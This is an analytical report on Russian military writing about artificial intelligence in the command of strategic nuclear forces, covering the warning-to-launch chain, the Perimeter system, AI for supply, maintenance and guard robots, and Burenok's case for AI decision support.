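# Russian military writing on artificial intelligence in the command of strategic nuclear forces

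## The command chain, the journals and the terms

Russian officers, defence-ministry researchers and weapons designers have been writing for years about which tasks in the command of nuclear missiles artificial intelligence should take on and which should stay with people. Most of this writing concerns the Strategic Rocket Forces (RVSN), also translated as the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate the country's land-based intercontinental missiles. The proposals range from supply planning for mobile missile units to software that helps judge whether an attack has begun. Two systems come up constantly. The missile attack warning system (SPRN) consists of the satellites, radars and command posts that detect and assess a missile attack on Russia. The automated combat control system (ASBU) is the network that carries launch orders from the top command to missile units and brings reports back.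 Adding AI to either system would change a procedure that Soviet designers worked out decades ago.

### From detection to launch

Outsiders know that procedure only in outline. One detailed account is the chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, in a 2001 book edited by the analyst Pavel Podvig. According to a note in the chapter, "almost no information" exists about the Russian command system, and the description is based on a few unclassified reports. Podvig re-examined the subject in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) and reached a different view on one important point. Both accounts describe a Soviet design. Podvig thinks the basics still hold because the reasons behind them have not changed, but he allows that some details may have changed.

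Infrared sensors on satellites can detect a missile as it launches. Radars detect it once it comes within range, which in most cases is 10 to 15 minutes after launch, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). Only the radars show accurately how large the attack is and where it is heading. In December 2025 Podvig counted one working satellite out of six, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025), when the system needs at least four. Days later Podvig wrote in the heading of a follow-up post that the satellites "may not be dead yet".

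A computer turns the sensor data into an alarm and grades it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that the system changes the threat level by itself. The operator reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error and should go no further. The designers once gave satellite operators a visual channel for judging the situation themselves, but later removed it. Ryabikhin reports that they reasoned that highly qualified specialists write and test the algorithm, while an operator has less training and may be in any emotional state.

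From there the alarm passes through the command posts of the warning forces and the air defence forces (now the Aerospace Forces) to the central command post of the General Staff, and duty officers at each level assess it. A large enough alarm may go up the chain without waiting for their assessments. On the night of 26 September 1983, the software reported several American missiles, and the alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically. The duty officer at the satellite centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, found no visual confirmation and then sent up his own assessment that the alarm was false. A commission later traced the fault to the way the software processed the signal in difficult lighting. Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated, since the General Staff could at most have started the next step in the chain, which does not launch anything.

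In peacetime the missile forces physically cannot carry out a launch order, because the links that would transmit it are not connected. The preliminary command connects them and makes a launch possible. If the General Staff judges an alarm valid, its duty officer sets up a conference call over a dedicated secure network. Podvig believes the call has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases" called Cheget. Ryabikhin adds that permission to use nuclear weapons takes effect only when the code arrives from at least two of the three briefcases.

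The two accounts differ on what must happen before the launch order. In the 2001 chapter, the leaders could order a launch once radar had confirmed the attack, and the main Soviet option was launch on warning, or firing before the enemy's warheads land. In Podvig's 2025 account, the General Staff would wait for positive confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's own territory, and the leaders could still decide not to answer. The Soviet Union first planned to ride out the whole attack and retaliate with what survived; from the early 1980s it prepared to fire while the attack was still going on. Russian doctrine has since moved further toward early launch, at least on paper. The 2020 and 2024 editions both name reliable data on a launch against Russia as a ground for nuclear use. Podvig reads this as making launch on warning a possible option, perhaps to keep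 an attacker guessing, but not as proof that it is the preferred plan. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, took the option seriously enough to urge the Russian and American presidents to give it up jointly.

If Russia waits for explosions before it fires, an AI program that analyzes radar data a minute faster would help the leadership little. If it might fire on warning alone, the extra minute could matter a lot, but so could an error in the analysis.

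The General Staff sends the launch order down the chain of command and over many backup channels at the same time. The order contains a unique authentication code and the codes that release the weapons. The rocket forces' main node is a central command post 30 metres underground at Vlasikha, near Moscow, staffed by four rotating shifts. According to Ryabikhin, almost six thousand officers are on duty across the service's combat posts. The fourth generation of the ASBU was introduced with the Yars missile. Ryabikhin wrote that the first elements of a fifth were due after 2016 and would allow orders to go directly to individual launchers.

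At the end of the command chain, missile crews first carry out the preliminary command and then, if it comes, the order to launch. They do not always follow orders sent over the network. In the mid-1970s a technical fault caused an automatically generated order for combat alert to go out to the whole command chain of the rocket forces, about thirty command centres. According to Podvig, one complied, while the rest recognised the mistake and did not act.

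The designers of this chain planned for a strike that killed the leadership. The preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch by itself if it has confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Giving launch authority in advance to a subordinate, or to a machine, is called pre-delegation. The command post could then send the order through Perimeter, a system of command rockets that broadcast the launch codes as they fly over the missile fields. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* puts the broadcast at 20 to 50 minutes and notes that silo missiles receiving it could fire without any action by their crews.

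Podvig, citing Soviet documents, finds that Perimeter never operated without people. Soviet planners discussed such a mode, but he finds that it lacked support in the leadership. Western writers often suppose that the system works without people, and call it the "Dead Hand". Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that artificial intelligence software sits at the centre of Perimeter. A reader's comment printed under Ryabikhin's essay responds by citing a 2003 book by Colonel Valery Yarynich, who wrote that Perimeter cannot prepare a launch order without its crew. Yarynich is a much better source on this point because he helped design the Soviet command system. It is not known how much freedom the crew has to decide for itself.

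The whole chain, including the grading of the alarm, the checks at several command posts and the conference call, has to work within the flight time of a missile. A land-based missile crosses between Russia and the United States in 30 minutes or less (The Japan Times, 2017). American submarines can fire from much closer, and Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, estimated that their missiles could arrive in about 15 minutes or even less, compared with about 25 minutes for Russian submarine missiles flying to the United States. Russia's warning radars also stand near the targets they protect, so they detect an attack late. Podvig calculated that Russia might have no detection from any source until about 20 minutes before impact, and no confirmation by both satellite and radar until 15 to 17 minutes before, or in some cases 10. The United States would in most cases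 have both 20 to 25 minutes before impact. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russian leaders would have 10 minutes to respond after radar detected a missile from the Norwegian Sea. Podvig concluded that Russia could not depend on launch on warning in peacetime, and that its planners expected a crisis to give them time to raise readiness before an attack.

### Who writes, and what an article is

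The best guide to the literature is Oleg Shakirov's bibliography, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, published by the European Leadership Network in 2023. Shakirov found two groups of authors who only occasionally overlap. One writes about strategic stability and arms control in international relations journals. The other writes in military journals and produces almost all the work on supply, early warning and the command of nuclear forces. Many of the original articles are hard to obtain, so foreign readers often know them only from Shakirov's summaries.

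*Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought) is the defence ministry's main journal of military theory. The Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences publishes another, whose contributors include Babenkov, Bavula and Mukhitov, from a logistics academy, a branch of the naval academy and the Baltic Fleet. A full member of the Academy presented their 2022 paper on training personnel for military AI, *Correlation of Personnel Training Needs with the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The Peter the Great academy trains officers for the Strategic Rocket Forces, and its staff write about that service's own problems. By Shakirov's account, the ministry's 46th Central Research Institute has led Russian research on military AI since 2021. Shakirov also reports that Vasily Burenok, the institute's head at the time of the bibliography, was president of the Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences.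 Burenok's theory of military AI belongs with the discussion of combat control.

An article in one of these journals is an officer's or a researcher's proposal or argument, not policy, so a single quotation from a colonel is weak evidence of Russian military thinking. When Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024), in *Iskusstvennyi intellekt* ("Artificial intelligence"), maintain that AI cannot replace the human intellect, which has a moral and spiritual side, they speak only for themselves. The defence ministry does have a policy document, a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which the then minister, Sergei Shoigu, approved in 2022 and the ministry has kept secret. Russian writers on the subject also disagree with one another. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a survey for the American research organisation CNA, found a prevalent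 view that an operator must stay in the decision, alongside predictions that full autonomy is inevitable. They also warned that many people who write and speak about AI do not necessarily understand the field.

Secrecy limits the articles in another way. Podvig describes a nuclear establishment that keeps its parts so separate that even insiders have trouble learning from past accidents. Some authors have probably never seen the systems they propose to improve, and those who have seen them probably leave out what they know. Either would lead to articles that discuss general models more than working equipment.

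### Soviet precedents

Shakirov's bibliography traces the subject to the cybernetics movement of the early 1960s. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1962 a new institute in Zelenograd, led by the physicist Vitaly Stafeyev, began work on neural networks for missile defence.

A few years later, in 1967, the secret edition of *Voennaya Mysl* carried an article that shows what "mathematical methods of troop control" meant in practice. *The Use of Mathematical Network Planning Methods in Military Affairs*, by Pospelov, Zubkov and Barishpolets (the CIA circulated a translation in 1978), proposes that staffs draw their work as a network. Each arrow is a task, and each junction marks the point at which some tasks end and others can begin. The longest route through the network, the critical path, sets the time for the whole job, so speeding up any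 other task does not shorten it. A group of officers at the Military Artillery Academy drew the preparation of one missile system as a network and found that 21 men could do the work of 29, which trials with troops confirmed. The article attributes the saving to better organisation, not a heavier load on each man.

They then considered a harder case, the time headquarters need to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in the field after detecting them. This staff work has no fixed sequence, because each step depends on what the last one found. So they assigned probabilities to the branches of the network and proposed running the model many times, a technique now known as Monte Carlo simulation. Each run yields a total time *T* and its own critical path. Many runs give the distribution of *T* and, for each task, the share of runs in which it lay on the critical path, which they called its coefficient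 of criticality. A task with a high coefficient is a bottleneck. The model also gives the probability of striking first, which is the probability that *T* is less than *E*, the time the enemy needs to fire. If this probability was too low, they wrote, the organisation of control needed radical change.

All this concerned missiles under the command of a front (a wartime group of armies), not the intercontinental force, but present-day authors would recognise the complaint. The 1967 article called "the struggle to gain time" one of the most important problems of nuclear war. It proposed doing calculations in peacetime and rearranging people's work, with the commander still making the decision.

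Colonel-engineer Viktor Bokarev speculated further in *Cybernetics and Warfare*, which the Soviet defence ministry published in 1969. The book dealt with modelling the human mind and with the growing interaction of people and machines in war. According to Shakirov's summary, Bokarev concluded that artificial reasoning was feasible in the future, despite many obstacles.

### What the terms mean

By 2009 the Strategic Rocket Forces had a definition of their own. Stefanovich, a researcher at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, quotes it from the service's encyclopaedia: AI in military affairs is a field of research whose models, systems and devices "imitate human intellectual activity", meaning perception and logical inference. The encyclopaedia divides the field into three areas of research:

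- knowledge-based systems, which reason from stored facts and rules;
- "neurosystems", that is, neural networks;
- heuristic search, in which a program looks for a good answer by rules of thumb because it cannot check every possibility.

For the rocket forces in particular, it lists decision support systems, expert systems, and intelligent weapons, chiefly missile guidance. Stefanovich finds the definition somewhat limited and closer to what specialists call narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. But the definition is also very broad in that it covers both software that follows written rules and neural networks trained on radar images, so readers of a Russian article can't tell from the word "AI" alone what sort of program the author has in mind.

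An expert system applies rules that specialists have written down, of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". It does not learn from data, and it can show which rules led to its answer; the encyclopaedia lists explaining the solution among an expert system's functions. It fails in situations that those specialists did not foresee. A neural network has no such list of rules. It adjusts a large number of internal values until its outputs fit the examples it trains on, so it can find patterns that nobody could have written down, for instance in a noisy radar signal. However, a person can hardly inspect its reasoning, and it may go wrong on inputs unlike its examples. A network for missile warning would have no examples of real attacks on Russia, so it would have to learn from tests, space launches and simulations.

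A decision support system, which may use either technique, is software that assesses a situation or proposes options, and a commander then decides. The obvious worry about such software is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Russian authors use "intellectualisation" to mean adding AI to existing automated systems, which is what most of them propose. The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes many Russian standards on the terminology and architecture of command systems, but the European Leadership Network report found no common language for AI even in discussions among Russians.

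English translations often blur the Russian distinction between automated and automatic systems. In an automated system (*avtomatizirovannaya*), machines do part of the work while a person performs or approves set steps. An automatic system (*avtomaticheskaya*) runs from start to finish with no human step. The chain from detection to launch contains both. The warning computer raises the threat level automatically, while the network that delivers the launch order is automated, a distinction on which the commander of the rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, has publicly insisted. The Soviet leadership turned down a version of Perimeter that would have been automatic. A proposal to automate a step may therefore mean giving an officer faster calculations or removing the officer from the step, and only the details of the article show which.

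## The case for automating supply, maintenance, guarding and communications

Russian authors disagree least about automating the delivery of fuel and spare parts, equipment checks, perimeter guarding and communications, none of which involves deciding to fire a missile. The Strategic Rocket Forces are still interested in the subject. Their Peter the Great academy scheduled a two-day conference for October 2024 on managing complex systems with intelligent technologies, and the organisers' notice lists communications and autonomous control among the topics.

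### Eight classes of task

Matvienko and Uvarov (2021) sorted the service's possible uses of AI into eight classes. Foreign readers know their article through Shakirov's bibliography for the European Leadership Network, which summarises each class in a phrase. These phrases give the task but hardly ever the method, so readers have to infer partly from the command chain what the software would do and how close it would come to a launch order.

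1. Managing communication networks, including finding the best path for traffic. Software would watch the load and the faults on each line and reroute messages. On the ASBU, the network that carries launch orders, this is very close to a launch. The software would have no part in giving the order, but it could affect how fast the order travels and whether it arrives.
2. Information security of automated systems. A program would look for intruders and altered messages. It is as near to a launch as the system it protects, and on the ASBU a false alarm could hold up a genuine order.
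3. Automated design of security systems and telecommunication networks. This is an engineer's tool, and the engineer finishes with it long before anyone sends an order over the network. It is the most remote of the eight, although a weakness in the design would stay in the network for years.
4. Decision support, both for daily management and for combat. This is the nearest to a launch order, because the software would advise the people who command the missiles.
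5. Guarding and defending fixed sites and the patrol routes of mobile launchers, with drones and robots. Such a machine might kill an intruder, but it has no connection to the missile.
6. Biometric authentication and analysis of behaviour. The machine would recognise a face or a fingerprint and flag unusual conduct. At a supply depot a mistake costs some time. At a command post it could keep a duty officer away from the console.
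7. Processing sensor signals to judge whether weapons are reliable. The summary does name a method here, the non-linear adaptive extrapolating filter. Such a filter takes a series of noisy readings, estimates the trend behind them and extends it into the future, correcting itself as new readings come in. It cannot launch anything, but commanders would learn from it which missiles they can count on.
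8. Input and pattern recognition. This is a general technique, and its distance from a launch depends on the pattern. Reading a scanned supply form is harmless, while recognising a missile on a radar screen belongs to attack warning.

Belavkin, of the Peter the Great academy, has worked on the second of these tasks. A paper in the online journal *Trudy MAI* presents a conceptual model of an "intellectualised" subsystem for securing a complex control system's information.

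Better routing, the first task on the list, may help launch orders less than the rest of the network's traffic. A launch order already goes out over many channels at once, so software that picks the best one adds little. If five channels each had an even chance of working, and failed independently of one another, the order would get through 97% of the time. A supply request or status report probably travels on fewer channels, so the choice of route could matter much more.

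Ordinary hardware can also bring the kind of gains that authors expect from AI. Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015) reports a defence ministry officer's statement that the fourth generation of the ASBU considerably raised the probability and range of delivering orders because of better communication equipment.

### Supplying missiles on the move

Mobile missiles are harder to supply than missiles in silos. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that mobile missiles can leave their bases and disperse once the leadership has raised readiness in a crisis. Their crews then need fuel, food and parts at changing locations, perhaps while an enemy is jamming radio communications.

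Isayev, Filatov, Fyodorov and Grevtsov (2015) proposed a mathematical model of an automated system to manage this supply, in wartime as well as in peace. Their article, too, is known mainly from surveys. Shakirov's bibliography for the European Leadership Network attributes the proposal to the Peter the Great academy and gives four figures:

- the management cycle becomes 1.9 times shorter;
- processing information takes 2.8 times less time on average;
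- making a decision takes 1.3 times less time;
- an order becomes twice as likely to get through under nuclear attack or electronic warfare.

The authors appear to have calculated these gains rather than measured them. The bibliography lists them as aims of the model, and Stefanovich introduces them with "according to estimates" and mentions no trial. The network-planning study of 1967, by contrast, was supported by trials with troops. Stefanovich also lists an expected large reduction in the information the units have to transmit. That could be useful in itself, since a dispersed unit that transmits less gives an enemy less to jam or to locate.

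The figures are at least consistent with one another if staffs spend somewhat more than half their time gathering and handling data, which is believable. If the management cycle consists only of processing information and deciding, and used to take ten hours, processing must have taken about 5.9 hours and deciding about 4.1 for the whole cycle to become 1.9 times shorter. Afterwards processing would take 2.1 hours and deciding 3.2, a total of 5.3. The machine would therefore seem to take over mostly paperwork. Deciding would grow from about 40% of the cycle to about 60%, and any further saving would have to come mainly from the time the officer takes to decide.

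The fourth figure is a doubling of the probability that orders arrive under nuclear attack or jamming. A probability can double only if it starts at 50% or below, so if the summary reports the claim correctly, the authors assumed that at least half of the orders would fail to arrive without the software. These are presumably supply orders, which do not have all the backup channels of a launch order. The doubling also depends on a guess about how much of the communication network survives, which nobody can test in peacetime. The time savings are easier to test, by running the same exercise with one staff using the software and another working by hand.

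It is also unclear how much AI the model contains. Stefanovich discusses it as an example of AI in logistics, but ordinary automation could also have the features he describes.

### Predicting when parts will fail

Gaivoronsky, Kartunin and Voytsekhovsky (2018) propose using a neural network to predict how much longer the components of a missile system will work. Their proposal appeared in a collection of conference abstracts and has become known abroad through Stefanovich and Shakirov. Stefanovich sees an obvious use for it, because the service still operates a lot of old equipment and has repeatedly extended the life of its missiles. If engineers knew which parts were about to fail, they could replace only those.

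The difficult step in such a forecast is deciding which measurements matter. Engineers use the term diagnostic features for signs of a machine's condition, such as its temperature, vibration or the current it draws. Some change long before a breakdown, while others hardly change at all. The 2018 model is mainly a method for working out how significant each feature is and how much weight to give it in the forecast. The three authors wanted to use the result later for various types of the service's weapons and equipment.

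They tested the model in a full-scale experiment on air-conditioning equipment, which Stefanovich describes as purely civilian. Air conditioners are a reasonable starting point because they run for long periods, wear out in ways that sensors can track, and cost little enough that an engineer can let one break. According to Stefanovich, the experiment confirmed that the model was viable, meaning that it can produce a usable forecast from a real machine and not only from simulated data. Stefanovich gives no error rate, so the accuracy of the forecasts is unknown.

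The experiment is much weaker evidence about missiles. An air conditioner wears out by running, but a missile sits idle for years and then has to work once. Its seals harden and its electronics corrode during that time, so the warning signs may be different, or there may be none that a sensor can detect. The network's weights for air conditioners would be useless for missiles. Only the training procedure could carry over, and it would need new examples.

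Those examples are scarce, because they have to include failures and no missile force can tolerate many. Test launches provide limited help. If engineers fired ten old missiles of one type without a single fault, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the others would fail. The approach looks more promising for equipment that runs all the time and exists in large numbers, such as generators, pumps and the engines of mobile launchers. A trial on one of these would be a sensible next step and would provide much stronger evidence than air conditioners do.

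### Guard robots

The defence ministry has been promising robot guards since at least 2014. In August of that year its spokesman Dmitry Andreyev said that robots would protect the launch sites of intercontinental missiles by 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014). The machine weighed 900 kilograms, carried a 12.7-millimetre machine gun and could fight for up to ten hours. Andreyev expected testing to finish by the end of the year, but The Moscow Times' *Russian Battle Robots Near Testing for Military Use* (2015) reported that the ministry was still preparing trials in the Astrakhan region the following January. A year later Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, said that tests of a mobile robot would be completed by the end of 2016, according to Sputnik's *Flawless Guard* (2016). Army Recognition's *Russia to start field-testing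 its new mobile robot* (2016) then announced field tests in a coming exercise. These may have been different machines, but the programme seems to have fallen behind schedule.

A stationary robot for guarding missile silos passed its military tests in 2016 with the missile formation at Kozelsk, south of Moscow. On the duty officer's command, it rises out of a concrete shaft and can be ready in less than 30 seconds. It fires bullets and grenades at targets up to 400 metres away. Soldiers playing saboteurs could not get near the protected site unnoticed. Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016) describes it as remotely controlled by an operator.

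Press reports on these robots use the word "automatic" loosely. Army Recognition writes that the silo robot fires in automatic and semi-automatic mode, which could refer only to the gun, as it would for a rifle. Sputnik's *Russian MoD Releases Video of Guard Robot Test With Grenade Launcher* (2016) cites a ministry statement that the mobile robot can aim at, follow and hit targets in automatic and semi-automatic modes. If the statement is accurate, the robot could find a person and shoot at them without any human action in between. The statement does not specify whether crews are allowed to use it that way.

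Sputnik reports that the guard robot's radar and cameras detect a person at about seven kilometres and a car at up to ten. A person walking at five kilometres an hour would need well over an hour to get from there to within 400 metres, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour would need nearly ten minutes. Forest or bad weather would shorten these times, and intruders would try to stay hidden. Still, an operator would usually have time to look at the picture, make a telephone call and send a patrol. Small drones are the exception, because the robot detects low-flying ones at several kilometres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in under two minutes.

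Later systems can do more without an operator. Shakirov's bibliography for the European Leadership Network describes the Dym-2, a remote-controlled defence system at Yars and Avangard launch sites that can also operate autonomously. It also reports that sites for the new Sarmat heavy missile will get gun turrets with neural networks that recognise people and objects. In 2023, satellite images showed new gun turrets at silos near Uzhur in Siberia that Russia was rebuilding for Sarmat, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM*. The images confirm the turrets but cannot show whether they use neural networks. Sarmat was late, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* records a successful test launch in May 2026. At Kozelsk, where the silo robot passed its tests, Russia completed the deployment of Yars in December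 2025.

The hardest part of robotic guarding is telling friend from foe. Aircraft can do this by radio, with a friendly aircraft returning the correct reply to a coded signal. A soldier walking back to a silo may not carry such a device, and a passing villager won't have one. The European Leadership Network bibliography describes research on neural networks that would label detected objects as friend or foe for robots guarding nuclear sites. A network can learn to tell a person from a deer, or a truck from a tractor, but an image may not show any difference between a Russian soldier and a saboteur in Russian uniform.

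False alarms are a greater problem because saboteurs are rare. If a thousand harmless people come into view for every saboteur, a network that judges correctly 99% of the time would raise about ten false alarms for each real one. An operator who checks each alarm can manage that, but a gun that fires by itself would mostly shoot harmless people. The problem is worse for mobile launchers, because they travel through places where outsiders are allowed to be. Biometric checks, which Matvienko and Uvarov also list, would help at a gate but hardly at several hundred metres in a forest.

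Outside the rocket forces, Ovchinnikov (2025), of the National Guard's engineering directorate, has proposed an integrated robotic security system for guarded facilities.

### How a supporting system can mislead command

Automating supporting systems can carry risk even though they are far from the launch decision, because their output is used elsewhere. Shakirov's report for the European Leadership Network urges nuclear-armed states to study how far AI in auxiliary systems could affect functions critical to nuclear command, and how to reduce the risk.

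False readiness data is the clearest example. Suppose a maintenance network wrongly estimates that a set of missiles will stay reliable for two more years. The estimate goes into a readiness list, a planning program assigns targets from the list, and a commander sees a force that can retaliate in full, even though some of the missiles will not fly. An error in the other direction might be more dangerous. If a network suddenly marked many missiles as close to failure, the result in a calm period would be inspections, but in a crisis it might persuade leaders that they were losing the ability to retaliate, which is a reason to fire sooner. Guard robots could add to the confusion by reporting saboteurs at several bases at once.

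People also make mistakes about readiness, but different people tend to make different mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists expects Russia to deploy 46 Sarmat missiles. If separate inspectors each had a 10% chance of misjudging a missile, they would misjudge about five, and a planner could allow for that. A single network judging all 46 might have a flaw that made it wrong about every one on the same day.

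Stefanovich warns that hostile interference with the systems that carry source data to decision support tools now has much more serious consequences. An attacker who cannot get into the ASBU might still reach a supply database, and a false entry there would look like any other when it reached headquarters.

Stefanovich reports no answer to this objection from the researchers who developed the supply and maintenance models. Matvienko and Uvarov include information security in their list, which would help against tampering but not against a forecast that is wrong without any tampering. A fair reply would be that the present records are not very accurate either, since officers fill them in by hand and may have reasons to report a missile as ready when it isn't.

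That reply is convincing only if someone keeps checking the network's assessments against the missiles themselves. This would not take many checks. If the network were wrong about half of the 46 missiles, engineers who opened five at random, and could recognise the fault when they saw it, would miss the problem only about once in forty times. But inspections cost money and take missiles off duty, and the maintenance model is attractive largely because it is meant to reduce their number.

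## Artificial intelligence in combat control and decision support

Software that advises a commander bears much more directly on a launch decision than software that orders spare parts, and Russian authors make bigger claims for it. Most of these claims concern the armed forces in general, and only a few texts deal with the Strategic Rocket Forces. A reader interested in nuclear command therefore has to judge whether each argument about armies and drones also applies to missiles.

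### The argument for machines in headquarters

The usual argument is that headquarters receive more information than their staffs can handle. Reports come in from satellites, radars, drones and subordinate units, and many are incomplete or contradict one another. By the time officers have sorted them out, the situation has changed. A machine could assess the situation, forecast what the enemy will do and propose a response in time for the commander to act on it.

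When reports arrive even slightly faster than a staff can check them, the backlog keeps growing. If ten officers each need two minutes to check a report, they clear five a minute between them. If six arrive every minute, 60 reports are waiting after an hour, and a new one has to wait 12 minutes for its turn. A supply staff could tolerate that delay, but a nuclear command staff could not, because 12 minutes is most of the flight time of a missile fired from a nearby submarine.

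Colonel General Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff Academy, wrote in *Voennaya Mysl* in January 2021 that the armed forces should introduce self-learning AI that analyses large bodies of data. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, quotes Zarudnitskiy's list of uses, from intelligence and weapons control to strategic forecasting and decision-making. Zarudnitskiy also expected AI to help produce new forms of military action, including operations by the strategic deterrent forces, which include nuclear weapons. Mentions of these forces are rare in this literature, and Zarudnitskiy does not explain in the quoted passage what AI would do in such an operation.

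CSIS finds two main roles for AI in Russian doctrine on command systems. One is processing and interpreting sensor data. The other is prediction, which includes forecasts, scenarios and recommendations to the commander, who keeps the authority to decide.

### Burenok's article of April 2021

Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general, published the fullest statement of the case in *Voennaya Mysl* in April 2021. The article is about the armed forces in general. Foreign readers know it mostly through Fink's review for the NATO Defense College, which translates long passages of it. Fink describes Burenok as a former head of the 46th Central Research Institute.

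Burenok criticizes the fashion in the press and military writing for calling almost any automated system AI, even one that runs on simple algorithms. He thinks this is harmful because people who confuse such systems with AI may neglect real AI, which is far harder to build than the most complex control system. He defines AI as a computer's ability to decide roughly as a person would in varied, fast-changing situations with incomplete information. The computer must also learn and adapt, even reprogramming itself when it meets a case its programmers did not foresee.

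This definition is much narrower than the one in the rocket forces' encyclopaedia, which counts expert systems as AI. Burenok would call an expert system automation, because it does not learn. According to Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025), the most developed Russian automated command systems are expert systems. The rocket forces could therefore truthfully report that they use AI in command while having nothing that Burenok would call AI.

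Burenok argues that commanding forces requires learning systems. Programmers can write an algorithm for controlling a weapon because the task is limited, but they cannot write algorithms for every case a commander may face, because "in the course of hostilities, similar situations do not repeat themselves". Automation has therefore only been able to prepare the initial information from which a commander decides. Burenok expects AI to combine reports into a complete picture of the combat zone, forecast the enemy's likely actions, suggest a concept for the commander's own operation and develop commands as the situation changes. He also lists the distribution of targets among weapons as a worldwide priority for AI.

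Situations that never repeat are also a problem for learning systems, which do badly on cases unlike their training examples. Conventional war provides examples, and according to CSIS the Russian military began systematically collecting data on drone operations and strike results in 2025. But a learning system for nuclear command would have only exercises and simulations to learn from, so it would learn their designers' assumptions about how a nuclear war would go.

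In nuclear command, unlike in the fighting Burenok describes, staffs also do most of the planning beforehand. The leadership would probably choose among strikes that officers had worked out in peacetime. This leaves less to improvise, which weakens the case for a machine that can improvise.

Burenok names five problems that developers in Russia and elsewhere still had to solve:

- putting political, military, technical and psychological knowledge into a form that a computer can use to identify threats;
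- modelling how people reason about combat from mixed information;
- letting specialists talk to the system in ordinary language, including informal commands when lives are at risk;
- building control algorithms that draw on stored knowledge and on a constant flow of intelligence, maps and weather data;
- training the system while it is at work.

Developers outside Russia have made the most progress on ordinary language, and chatbots now converse fluently. In 2019, Yampolsky proposed an intelligent system that would draft a headquarters' plans, orders and reports, in *A conceptual approach to improving the work of military command bodies*. This was ambitious at the time, but language models now do this sort of drafting routinely. According to CSIS, the Russian military nevertheless rates its text-processing AI at only 1 to 3 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, and its image and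 signal processing at 6 to 9. A rating of 1 means that researchers have established the basic principle, and 9 that the technology works in real operations. CSIS attributes the low score for text partly to a shortage of certified software and to organisational barriers, which better models would not remove.

Training a system while it works would be the hardest of the five to accept in nuclear command. Engineers can test and certify a program, but if it keeps learning, the version on duty a month later is no longer the one they tested. They could freeze it after testing, but it would then lose the adaptability that Burenok regards as the main difference between AI and automation.

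Burenok also argued against building a general artificial mind, because he thought a system for a wide range of tasks would take too much labour and perform worse than a specialised one. This part of the article has dated, since developers now often adapt one broadly trained model to many jobs. CSIS found Russian military developers doing this with freely available foreign models such as Qwen and LLaMA.

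He ends the article by warning that it is very risky to let even the most perfect system plan and carry out its own behaviour. This is an odd conclusion, since he defines AI by its ability to decide. The warning and the definition are consistent if the machine works out a decision and a person has to approve it, which is roughly how other Russian writers describe decision support.

### Other articles, and the unified information space

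Stepshin and Anikonov (2021) and Serzhantov, Smolovyi and Terent'ev (2022) make a similar case for the armed forces in general. Their articles have reached foreign readers chiefly through Puranen and Kukkola's survey of Russian military and security journals from 2014 to October 2024. Puranen and Kukkola cite the two articles together for the claims that AI can make decisions in war from incomplete information as the situation changes, and that it can decisively affect the speed and precision of command and the effectiveness of fire. As summarized in the survey, the articles are so similar to Burenok's that they add little independent support, and Puranen and Kukkola report no trial supporting either article.

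Puranen and Kukkola found that Zarudnitskiy and others predicted AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective. The range is so wide that it seems more like a guess than a measurement.

Puranen and Kukkola report that Kozichev, Sukhorutchenko and Kargin (2022) discuss an AI-based "unified information space" for the armed forces, which would give commanders' automated systems more reliable information in closer to real time. The general idea is that every headquarters works from the same data in the same format. Connecting every pair of 20 systems that each use their own format may take up to 190 separate links, while a common format needs only 20, one for each system. AI could then help match data from different sources, for example by recognising that a radar track and a satellite report describe the same aircraft.

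In nuclear command, duty officers at several posts check a missile alarm in turn. If they share one picture, a false entry in the common data could mislead all of them at once. Designers could keep some sources separate for this reason, but the information space would then be less unified.

Russia still has trouble with the common format. In 2025 Protasov and colleagues wrote in *Voennaya Mysl* about current problems in standardising automated command systems. CSIS, which cites their article, reports that developers learn what users need partly through paper questionnaires, and that several organisations own the data without clear responsibility for it. The results include delays, duplication and inconsistent datasets. An AI system meant to resolve these contradictions would reproduce them if it were trained on such data.

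### What the combat control system does

The ASBU has more limited functions than the systems Burenok imagines. It transmits orders, exchanges information and monitors the readiness of individual missiles and launchers, according to Altair's *Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN* (2011), a Polish report on the system's fourth generation. The rocket forces had begun to introduce this version that spring. It could take changes to the strike plan into account in real time and assign new targets to missiles. It could also bypass intermediate command posts and send information by satellite straight to the launchers, so that losing a command post would not cut them off.

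The designers built at least three parallel sets of equipment into each part of the system, for both data processing and communications. The system locates faults fully automatically and identifies the single standard part that a technician has to replace. Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, also promised triple redundancy in an interview with Izvestia, as reported by DefenceTalk. He said command links became more important as the launch systems aged.

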